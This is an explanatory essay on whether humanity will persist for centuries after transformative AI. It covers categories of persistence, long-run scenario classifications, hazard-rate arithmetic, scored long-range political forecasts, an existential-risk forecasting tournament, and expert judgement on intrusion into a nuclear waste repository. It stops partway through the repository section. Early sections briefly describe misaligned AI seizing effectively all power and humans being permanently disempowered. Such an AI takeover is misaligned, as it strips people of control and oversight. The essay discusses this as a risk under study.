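# Will humans still exist centuries after transformative AI? What can and cannot be predicted

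## What it would mean for humans to persist

Philosophers, demographers, economists, astronomers and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) all study the long-term future of humanity. The central question is whether there will be people in the year 2500 and whether we would recognise them. For most of history, few people would have thought to ask this. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) reports the economist Robert Heilbroner's thesis that people before about the eighteenth century expected their material conditions to stay the same. Later generations in industrial countries came to see the future as promising, and since the Second World War they have also seen it as threatening.

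Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It might end the human species, change it past recognition, or leave it alive with no say in what happens. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for another.

### Four things that can last or end

Humans could persist in at least four senses. *Homo sapiens* could survive as a biological species. A population could go on living in ways that people today would recognise, with childhood, work, families, ageing and death. Greatly changed descendants could survive, where "descendants" means beings that come from present humans by birth, modification or copying. These include people altered beyond recognition and brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave as those people would. Lastly, humans could keep their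 influence over events.

Any of these can end while others go on. A society of brain emulations could run its own affairs after the last biological human died. Billions of healthy people could live under machines they could not overrule. Humans might survive even an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject) seizes effectively all power. AI successors are AI systems that take humanity's place without being copies of any human. If only they remained, intelligence would continue on Earth, but none of the four kinds of human persistence would.

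*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. Human extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, which could happen even amid prosperity.

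Extinction, permanent collapse and disempowerment do not imply one another. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would not by itself kill everyone. A collapse that lasts for centuries may not be permanent, because the society may still be able to rebuild. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people and institutions handed one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer reverse the arrangement.

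This affects how to calculate the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of reaching at least one of the three endpoints as a sum of two parts. The first is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe multiplied by the chance of reaching an endpoint given that catastrophe. The second is the chance of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe. Anyone who estimates only the risk from disasters in effect sets the second part to zero. The paper gives no numbers for either part. It also classes extinction as the loss of humanity's future, assuming that no successor would carry that future on. Anyone who rejects this assumption has to say what counts as continuity, and biology doesn't help answer that question.

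### Two classifications of the long run

Bostrom sorts long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction can happen in two ways. The species can die out with no meaningful continuation, or it can turn into something so different that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls, recovers and falls again. On a plateau, technology levels off before it fundamentally alters the human condition. A posthuman condition, in Bostrom's usage, meets at least one of several tests:

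- more than a trillion people;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of the population with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time;
- psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change of comparable depth.

Bostrom notes that if the yearly risk of dying never rose above its level at age 20, people would live for roughly a thousand years on average. A world that only halted ageing would therefore already be posthuman by his tests, even if everyone in it belonged to *Homo sapiens*. This means the four kinds of persistence don't correspond one-to-one with Bostrom's families.

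| Outcome | Biological species | Recognisable ways of life | Greatly changed descendants | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by dying out | Ends | End | None | Ends |
| Extinction by transformation | Ends | End | Continue | Depends on whether descendants count as human |
| Recurrent collapse | Continues | Continue, with interruptions | Few or none | Open |
| Plateau | Continues | Continue | Few or none | Open |
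| Posthumanity | Open | End for most people | Likely | Open |

Most rows don't specify human influence because Bostrom sorts futures by level of technological development, not by who directs it. Humans could be permanently disempowered in either a plateau or a posthuman future.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) uses different categories, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists as status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical. In a status quo trajectory, the species and its recognisable ways of life continue. Catastrophe includes both extinction and a collapse with survivors. Greatly changed descendants belong mainly under technological transformation. An astronomical trajectory, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth, might involve such descendants, ordinary humans or both. The paper also has no separate category for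 influence.

Bostrom argues that recurrent collapse and plateau grow less likely the longer the period considered. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that destroys every advanced civilisation without killing the species, and that none of those civilisations can fix. If each cycle has some chance of breaking the pattern, and that chance does not fall towards zero too quickly, the pattern will eventually break with probability one. He also sees no physical law that would impose a permanent plateau, and a long series of solvable problems would only delay development. For a plateau to be permanent, humanity would have to give up further development everywhere and for good, perhaps under a very stable surveillance state. This would be a case of lock-in, in which some feature of society stays fixed for an extremely long time.

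That argument is strongest over tens of thousands of years. Bostrom thinks a few centuries might be long enough for the scenarios to play out, but a plateau lasting until 2500 would be much easier to explain than a permanent one. The argument's strength over centuries depends on how fast technology advances.

### Why AI matters to a question about centuries

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Each year, developers increase the computation in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance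 about threefold, and improvements after the main training add perhaps another threefold, for a combined gain of more than thirtyfold. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI contributes a tiny share of it, but once AI's share rivals the human share, the total begins to grow at close to AI's own rate.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. The threefold gain after training is an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic, and the 90% confidence interval for training computation between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

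To illustrate how fast change could come, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than other fields, while drug development would still wait for slow experiments and human deliberation would hardly speed up. If they are right, calendar time is a poor guide to how much will have changed by 2500, and decisions made within a few years could determine which kinds of persistence remain possible.

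There are serious doubts about the premise that transformative AI will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats exponential growth as one of three possible worlds, alongside steady growth and stagnation, with the outcome depending on whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster. Sceptics such as Modis add that war or economic crisis could interrupt any of these paths. Bostrom argues that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so intelligence would have to grow faster than the difficulty of each further step.

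*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, agrees that forecasts of massive change within a few years are unrealistic, but argues that the obstacles will hold only for a while. In its scenario, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and double their number every year. After ten doublings there are ten million, and if the doubling time then falls to six months, there are ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that robots could build complete copies of themselves from asteroid rock, which the scenario assumes. One reader also objected that, on a logarithmic scale, world output since 1950 looks like ordinary exponential growth, without the rising growth rate that the essay reports in the longer historical record.

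Forecasts differ widely on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do, will arrive. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The forecast was mid-2030 when MacAskill and Moorhouse consulted it in February 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports medians of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and are based on a demanding definition of it.

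### The hazard rate

Whatever the date, a question about centuries needs a way to turn yearly risks into long-run ones. The hazard rate is the chance per year that something still in existence comes to an end. If the rate is r, the chance of lasting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of lasting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The chance P of an end at some point within T years is the remainder:

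P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of an end within 100 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, and the chance of one between 2026 and 2500 is 99.1%. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of an end before 2500 is 37.8%. Each of the four kinds of persistence has its own hazard rate, and the rate for recognisable ways of life could be much higher than the rate for the species.

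The formula also lets us compare estimates for different periods. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave it at least a 50% chance of not surviving the twenty-first century. If the risk is constant within each period, these estimates equal about 0.07% and at least 0.7% a year, a tenfold difference. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

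Small differences in estimates of yearly risk become large over centuries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses tournament forecasts to estimate the yearly chance that the world stays in its current "epistemic regime", which a catastrophe or transformative AI would end. Superforecasters' answers imply 99.85% and domain experts' 99.3%. If those yearly chances stayed the same until 2500, the chance of still being in the regime would be 49% based on the superforecasters' answers and 3.6% based on the experts'. Both results are probably too low, because the calculation counts any event that kills 10% of humanity as an exit from the regime.

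These results all assume that r stays constant, but Bostrom gives reasons why it might fall. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, might bring grave danger at first and better foresight afterwards. Self-sustaining settlements in space would spread the risk. The most dangerous inventions might also all arrive within a few centuries, and a civilisation that survived them would then face less risk. If r starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year, P reaches about 35% after a century and never exceeds 40%. If new technologies raise r instead, the constant-rate figure is too low.

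### Grounds for a claim about the far future

Claims about the far future can rest on extrapolation from a past record, on limits set by physics or arithmetic, or on a conditional model. Extrapolation needs a relevant record. Humans have survived volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, which is good evidence that such hazards will not kill everyone soon, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence. Extrapolating growth rates raises the same problem. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) recounts that in 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed energy use would keep growing by 1% a year. At that rate, human consumption would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of a hundred billion such stars in 5,800. The rate would have to hold for far longer than anyone has observed it.

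Physics can show where such a curve must bend. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), the second paper with that title, examines luminosity and mass as limits to growth. It points out that a civilisation at or beyond the limit set by starlight would need to draw more from its surroundings, for instance by harvesting the mass of stars directly. Limits of this kind can be more certain than forecasts for next year. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour but who will certainly have arrived after five. Physical limits narrow the possibilities without showing which one will happen, and a limit on energy applies equally to humans, their descendants and AI successors.

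The hazard formula is a very small conditional model, meaning that it works out what would follow if certain assumptions held. Haqq-Misra and colleagues built a larger set by combining two kinds of economy, four forms of rule and two forms of society with a separate set of technological factors, then discarding inconsistent combinations and merging similar ones. This left ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years. A later simulation, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), ran each scenario 200 times with varied parameters. "Big Brother" averaged nearly ten collapses per run, while "Golden Age" never collapsed because its story assumes abundance. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities to the ten scenarios, and they excluded human extinction from the start, so humanity survives every simulated collapse by assumption.

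## Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored 25 years later

The hazard formula takes a yearly risk as its input, and for events without a long record, that risk is usually somebody's judgement. Researchers have little evidence on how accurate such judgements are over decades, because they have to wait decades to collect it. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored one of the few sets of forecasts old enough to test. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had gathered them in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project on expert political judgement, in which most forecasts covered one to five years. A few of his questions covered 25 years, and by 2022 he could check the answers.

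### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock classed 4 of the 1988 group as specialists on nuclear proliferation because they said much of their career had involved the subject, and 11 of the 1997 group because they said they had written about it. He classed nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders and secession by a similar test. The others were well-educated generalists.

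In both years the forecasters considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, including Pakistan, Iran, Sweden and terrorist groups as a class. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change, either because a breakaway movement won territory and recognition from at least one other state or because force or negotiation moved a boundary between states.

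Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions of moderate difficulty. Nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead, and it takes no skill to see that Iceland is unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. They therefore chose variables for which between 5% and 25% of cases had to change over 25 years. Nuclear proliferation occurred in 12% of cases (5 of 42 questions) and border changes in 23% (9 of 40). The five proliferation cases covered only three events, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

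The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They gave probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so they had to round any chance below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

### How accuracy fell with distance

The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome x. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

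Brier score = (f − x)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when events are rare, so Tetlock and colleagues added two mechanical rules for comparison. One rule always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability equal to the share of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

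| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | No-change rule | Actual-share rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
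| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, with error growing by about 0.002 for each additional year on proliferation and 0.005 on borders. Even at 25 years, they were more accurate than both rules on both subjects.

The proliferation specialists were better than the generalists at distinguishing countries that would go on to declare weapons from those that would not. At 25 years, the specialists had given the first group an average chance of 72% and the second 9%, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. Across all horizons, when specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage on borders, and at 25 years they had given the changes that occurred a slightly lower chance than generalists had (37% against 41%).

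One forecaster wrote in 1997 that South Asia and North Korea were the main worries, because sanctions could not hold back nationalist feeling there, and that North Korea was five to ten years away from a nuclear weapon. North Korea tested one nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' answers: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. They also suggest that specialists did no better on borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what causes secession.

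The specialists' lead on proliferation is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the 126 pairs of scores in the test come from only 42 questions at three overlapping horizons, and only three countries ever changed status.

### If history had gone differently

The specialists may have been lucky, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had occurred. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, from a standardised effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. A wider arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired them would have made everyone's scores much worse and cut the lead to 0.36. In the border forecasts, independence for Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have raised the errors a little and left specialists and generalists with similar scores.

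In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 5% on average for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one had done so by 2022, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had used one between 1997 and 2007, the others would have scored better, at 0.73 against 0.85.

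That reversal is a matter of arithmetic, since whoever gives an event the lower chance scores worse if it happens. This is a serious problem for forecasts of extinction, because people who dismiss a catastrophe score well until it happens, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the scores. For extreme risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened.

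The same people also forecast nuclear war over 50 and 100 years. The specialists' averages were 29% and 40%, and the others' were 30% and 42%. The 100-year forecasts won't be settled until 2097. The specialists' answers for 10 and 100 years both fit a constant risk of about 0.5% a year. The others' ten-year forecast of 13% would compound to about 75% over a century, far above the 42% they gave. On the proliferation and border questions, too, most people's estimates rose too slowly over longer periods, and proliferation specialists came closest to compounding the risk correctly. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, and because the two groups nearly agree about 2097, the specialists' better record so far doesn't help us choose between their forecasts.

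### Is long-range forecasting futile?

Tetlock and colleagues set up the study to test two opposing views. "Radical Skeptics" think that tiny differences in starting conditions send history down different paths, and that nobody can measure those differences well enough, so any apparent foresight over decades is luck. "Moderate Meliorists" think that some social systems resist small disturbances and stay predictable for a long time. They expect pockets of predictability whose size depends on the subject, the period and the forecaster. Tetlock once leaned towards the sceptics. In a 2015 book, quoted in a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

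The proliferation results count against the strongest sceptical claim. The specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues left out easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil and counted only the three countries that did declare weapons. They also kept it when the researchers added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first check is weak, because anyone who gave high probabilities would score well on it. The wider checks are more convincing because they include countries that never declared weapons.

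Sceptics can point to the border questions, where specialist knowledge added nothing and accuracy fell faster. They can also object that the researchers deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a chance, and that the period was fairly calm. Tetlock and colleagues accept both objections and also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a probability scale too coarse for rare events and too little time for the forecasters to think. They asked 25-year questions only sporadically because they did not expect to find any skill at that range.

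They do not declare a winner, because each school can explain away almost any result. They propose that the two sides design the next study together and commit in advance to what would change their minds. No sceptic has yet agreed to such a bet, but in a hypothetical one, sceptics might predict that expertise has no effect beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists might predict an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed effect of 0.4 would then be four standard deviations from the sceptics' prediction but only 1.3 from the meliorists'.

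### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

The evidence rests on 47 sets of answers, even though people have made long-range forecasts for generations. Luke Muehlhauser looked for more evidence in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. Others are precise, but the records needed to check them are missing. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or older in 2000. When researchers tried to check it, their two sources gave different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and older.

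Even when a forecast can be marked right or wrong, the forecaster has rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each but a poor one if they were 90% sure. There is also usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether they were hard to make. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. The studies were also seldom designed to show why one method did better than another.

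Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but it also had problems. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts. Muehlhauser concluded that Tetlock's projects came closest to what he was looking for. But Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement reported only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the rest had not yet come due. Open Philanthropy later helped pay for scoring them.

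### A tournament about extinction

Tetlock also worked on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included direct questions about human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers also encouraged debate between the two groups. Each team wrote up the strongest case for its median forecast, along with arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

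Forecasting tournaments ordinarily reward accuracy, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that such tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

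In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a global catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, so a few thousand people could still be alive. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who thought one danger was likely also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

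Months of paid argument barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they face little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

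Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. They described slow written exchanges, hastily written notes and teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. One recalled that they often waited more than a week for feedback. Attrition may also have contributed, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament was not designed to separate these explanations.

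There are also reasons to doubt the 6% and the 1%. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the 6% is a poor guide to what experts in general think. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, after seeing different examples, estimated risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but could not say by how much. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

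### How the short-range questions turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

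| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off, so their record doesn't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but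 it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so these results are almost no help in choosing between 1% and 6%. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

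AI systems now make forecasts too. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. If the institute is right, AI has again come close to progressing faster than forecasters expected.

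Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim. The benchmark compares AI with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to quarterly contests on Metaculus in which professional human forecasters still lead by a wide margin. Even if AI clearly won on short-term questions, that would not show that humans or AI can forecast the twenty-third century.

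### From 25 years to several centuries

Tetlock and colleagues did try to extend their results. They fitted this curve to the Brier scores, where t is the number of years ahead:

Brier score(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

The error starts at zero and rises towards 1. α is the horizon at which it would reach 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On this curve, soon after the 50-year mark, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who always answers 50%, while proliferation specialists would still do much better than that after 100 years. However, the curve is based on scores at only three horizons, and 50% is a poor benchmark for rare events, because always predicting no change would also beat it if fewer than a quarter of cases changed.

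In the extinction tournament, the median superforecaster expected human extinction around the year 15,000 and the median expert around 6261, according to Williams, who wrote up these answers with the institute. These dates are much later than the same groups' forecasts for 2100 would suggest. If the yearly risk stayed at the level implied by the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, extinction would become more likely than not only around the year 7400. At the level implied by the experts' 6%, the date would be around 2900. The comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions with different definitions, but it suggests that many participants expect the danger to fall after this century. Their teams disagreed about whether it will.

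The estimated chance of extinction by 2500 depends heavily on whether we assume a constant or a falling risk. At constant rates, the 1% and 6% forecasts would imply chances of about 6% and 32%. We cannot tell from any scored forecast whether to use a constant rate.

The long-range questions also defined "human" broadly, as any biological creature with an unbroken chain of live births back to people alive in 2022. Descendants changed beyond recognition would count, but brain emulations would not. A forecast that humans will last until the year 15,000 could therefore be correct even if they no longer lived in familiar ways or had any influence.

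The year 2500 is 474 years away, almost nineteen times the longest horizon that Tetlock could score. The forecasts he scored were also about a world that kept working in much the same way, with states that wanted weapons for familiar reasons and rivals that tried to stop them. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the underlying rate of change becomes unstable, and transformative AI could make it unstable. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, 25 years of ordinary change could happen in two and a half. Meliorists reply that one could ignore good track records altogether only if one were certain that such a break will wipe out everything the past can teach. This is a fair reason to give those records some weight, but nobody has measured how much they deserve after such a break.

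## Planning a nuclear waste repository for 10,000 years

Regulations required American nuclear waste officials to estimate what people might do over the next 10,000 years, 400 times the longest horizon that Tetlock and colleagues scored. Their site was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), 655 metres down in a bed of salt about 42 kilometres east of Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes waste from the country's nuclear weapons programme that contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium.

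### The duty to consider future drillers

In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a standard for such sites. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for WIPP, had to show a "reasonable expectation" that radioactive releases would stay within set limits for 10,000 years. It had to use a performance assessment, which combines the probability of each event that might disturb the site with computer estimates of how much radioactivity would then escape. The result is a curve showing the chance that releases will exceed any given size. The Department could ignore an event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which is about 1 in 100 million a year if the chance is the same every year.

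*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) cites calculations in which no radioactive material leaves the undisturbed repository for 50,000 years. The main danger came from people, who might unknowingly drill through the waste while looking for oil or gas and bring some of it to the surface. Tierney's *Probability of Intrusion by Exploratory Drilling at the WIPP Site* also treats such drilling as a credible way for radioactivity to escape.

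EPA's guidance allowed the Department to treat exploratory drilling as the worst kind of intrusion and to assume no more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down this part of the standard in 1987, but the Department and the state of New Mexico agreed to keep following it. The WIPP Land Withdrawal Act of 1992 then required the Department to submit its 10,000-year analyses to EPA.

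### Sixteen experts and four ways of dividing the future

No experiment could measure how often future people would drill, so Sandia National Laboratories, which was doing the assessment, relied on expert judgement. In 1990 it asked scientific societies, government agencies and public interest groups for nominations and received 126. A committee of three professors chose 16 people and sorted them into four teams. They included physicists, a sociologist, a historian and an environmental lawyer. One of the physicists, Gregory Benford, also wrote science fiction. The experts toured the site and spent two months developing their views of the future. They then returned to Albuquerque, where Hora and von Winterfeldt helped them express those views as probabilities.

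Two teams, Southwest and Washington A, divided the future into a few broad types. They estimated the chance of each type and the chance that someone would break into the waste if it came about. The total chance of intrusion is then the sum over all the futures:

P(intrusion) = Σ P(future) × P(intrusion given that future)

The table gives the averages of the team members' answers. The Southwest team's figures apply only if the United States has lost control of the area, which the team thought 99.9% likely.

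| Team | Future | Chance of this future | Chance of intrusion in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | Technology keeps advancing | 47.5% | 2% |
| Southwest | Technology declines | 8.75% | 11.3% |
| Southwest | Technology declines and recovers | 43.75% | 13.8% |
| Washington A | Present growth continues | 25.5% | 35% |
| Washington A | Resource use rises radically | 22.75% | 85% |
| Washington A | War or political upheaval | 16.75% | 85% |
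| Washington A | Population and resource use level off | 35% | 10% |

The Southwest total is about 8%, with individual members' totals ranging from 3% to 22%. Three quarters of the 8% comes from the future in which technology declines and recovers. People would forget the site during the decline and later regain the ability to drill. If technology advanced without declining, people would probably detect the waste and know how to make it harmless.

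For Washington A, three members' answers imply totals of 37% to 40%, and the fourth member's imply 70%. When first asked for an overall figure, the fourth member had said 7%. He expected guards or other active controls to protect the site for a long time, but his later answers assumed there would be none, so his estimate depended mostly on whether anyone would still be looking after the site.

His colleagues doubted that anyone would. If present growth continued, they thought, the chance that active controls still existed would halve every 25 years:

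P(controls after t years) = 0.5^(t/25)

That gives 6% after 100 years and 0.4% after 200, equivalent to a hazard rate of 2.7% a year. The fourth member put the chance at 90% after 200 years and thought it would reach zero only after 2,000 years.

The other two teams started from specific activities. The Boston team worked backwards from events that could damage the repository, such as drilling or flooding, to the kinds of society that might cause them. In each of its three periods, it gave a 70% to 80% chance that technology would be more advanced than in 1990. Even in a society with more advanced technology, it estimated that the chance of people knowing exactly where the waste was and why it was dangerous would fall from 75% in the first 300 years to 45% up to year 3,000 and 31% after that. The 31% is an average of answers that ranged from 0% to 85%.

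The Boston team used some crude categories. It expected a world population of 10 to 20 billion after 100 years, but its probability estimates allowed only for populations below 10 billion or above 20 billion.

The Washington B team combined wealth and technology, climate, resource prices and the quality of government. It gave an 80% chance that government would control the site prudently and effectively in the first 200 years, and a one in three chance afterwards. The team also discussed nuclear war, deadly new diseases and an attack from outer space, but judged each too unlikely to affect the totals much. None of the four teams included human survival as a factor, because they were estimating the danger to future people and so assumed that such people would exist.

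### How far the teams disagreed

Boston and Washington B mostly estimated how often people would drill, so Hora and colleagues had to convert their answers before comparing them with the others. The repository covers about 0.2 square miles, and waste lies under 22% of that area. If companies drill n boreholes per square mile at random places and times, the chance that at least one hits waste is:

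P = 1 − e^(−n × 0.2 × 0.22)

Boston's estimates imply 0.86 boreholes per square mile, which makes the chance 3.7%. The next table gives the converted estimates for 10,000 years. A dash means the team gave no separate estimate.

| Route into the waste | Boston | Southwest | Washington A | Washington B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling or digging for resources | 3.7% | 6.9% | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| Advanced mining, tunnelling or machines | – | 0.9% | 15.8% | – |
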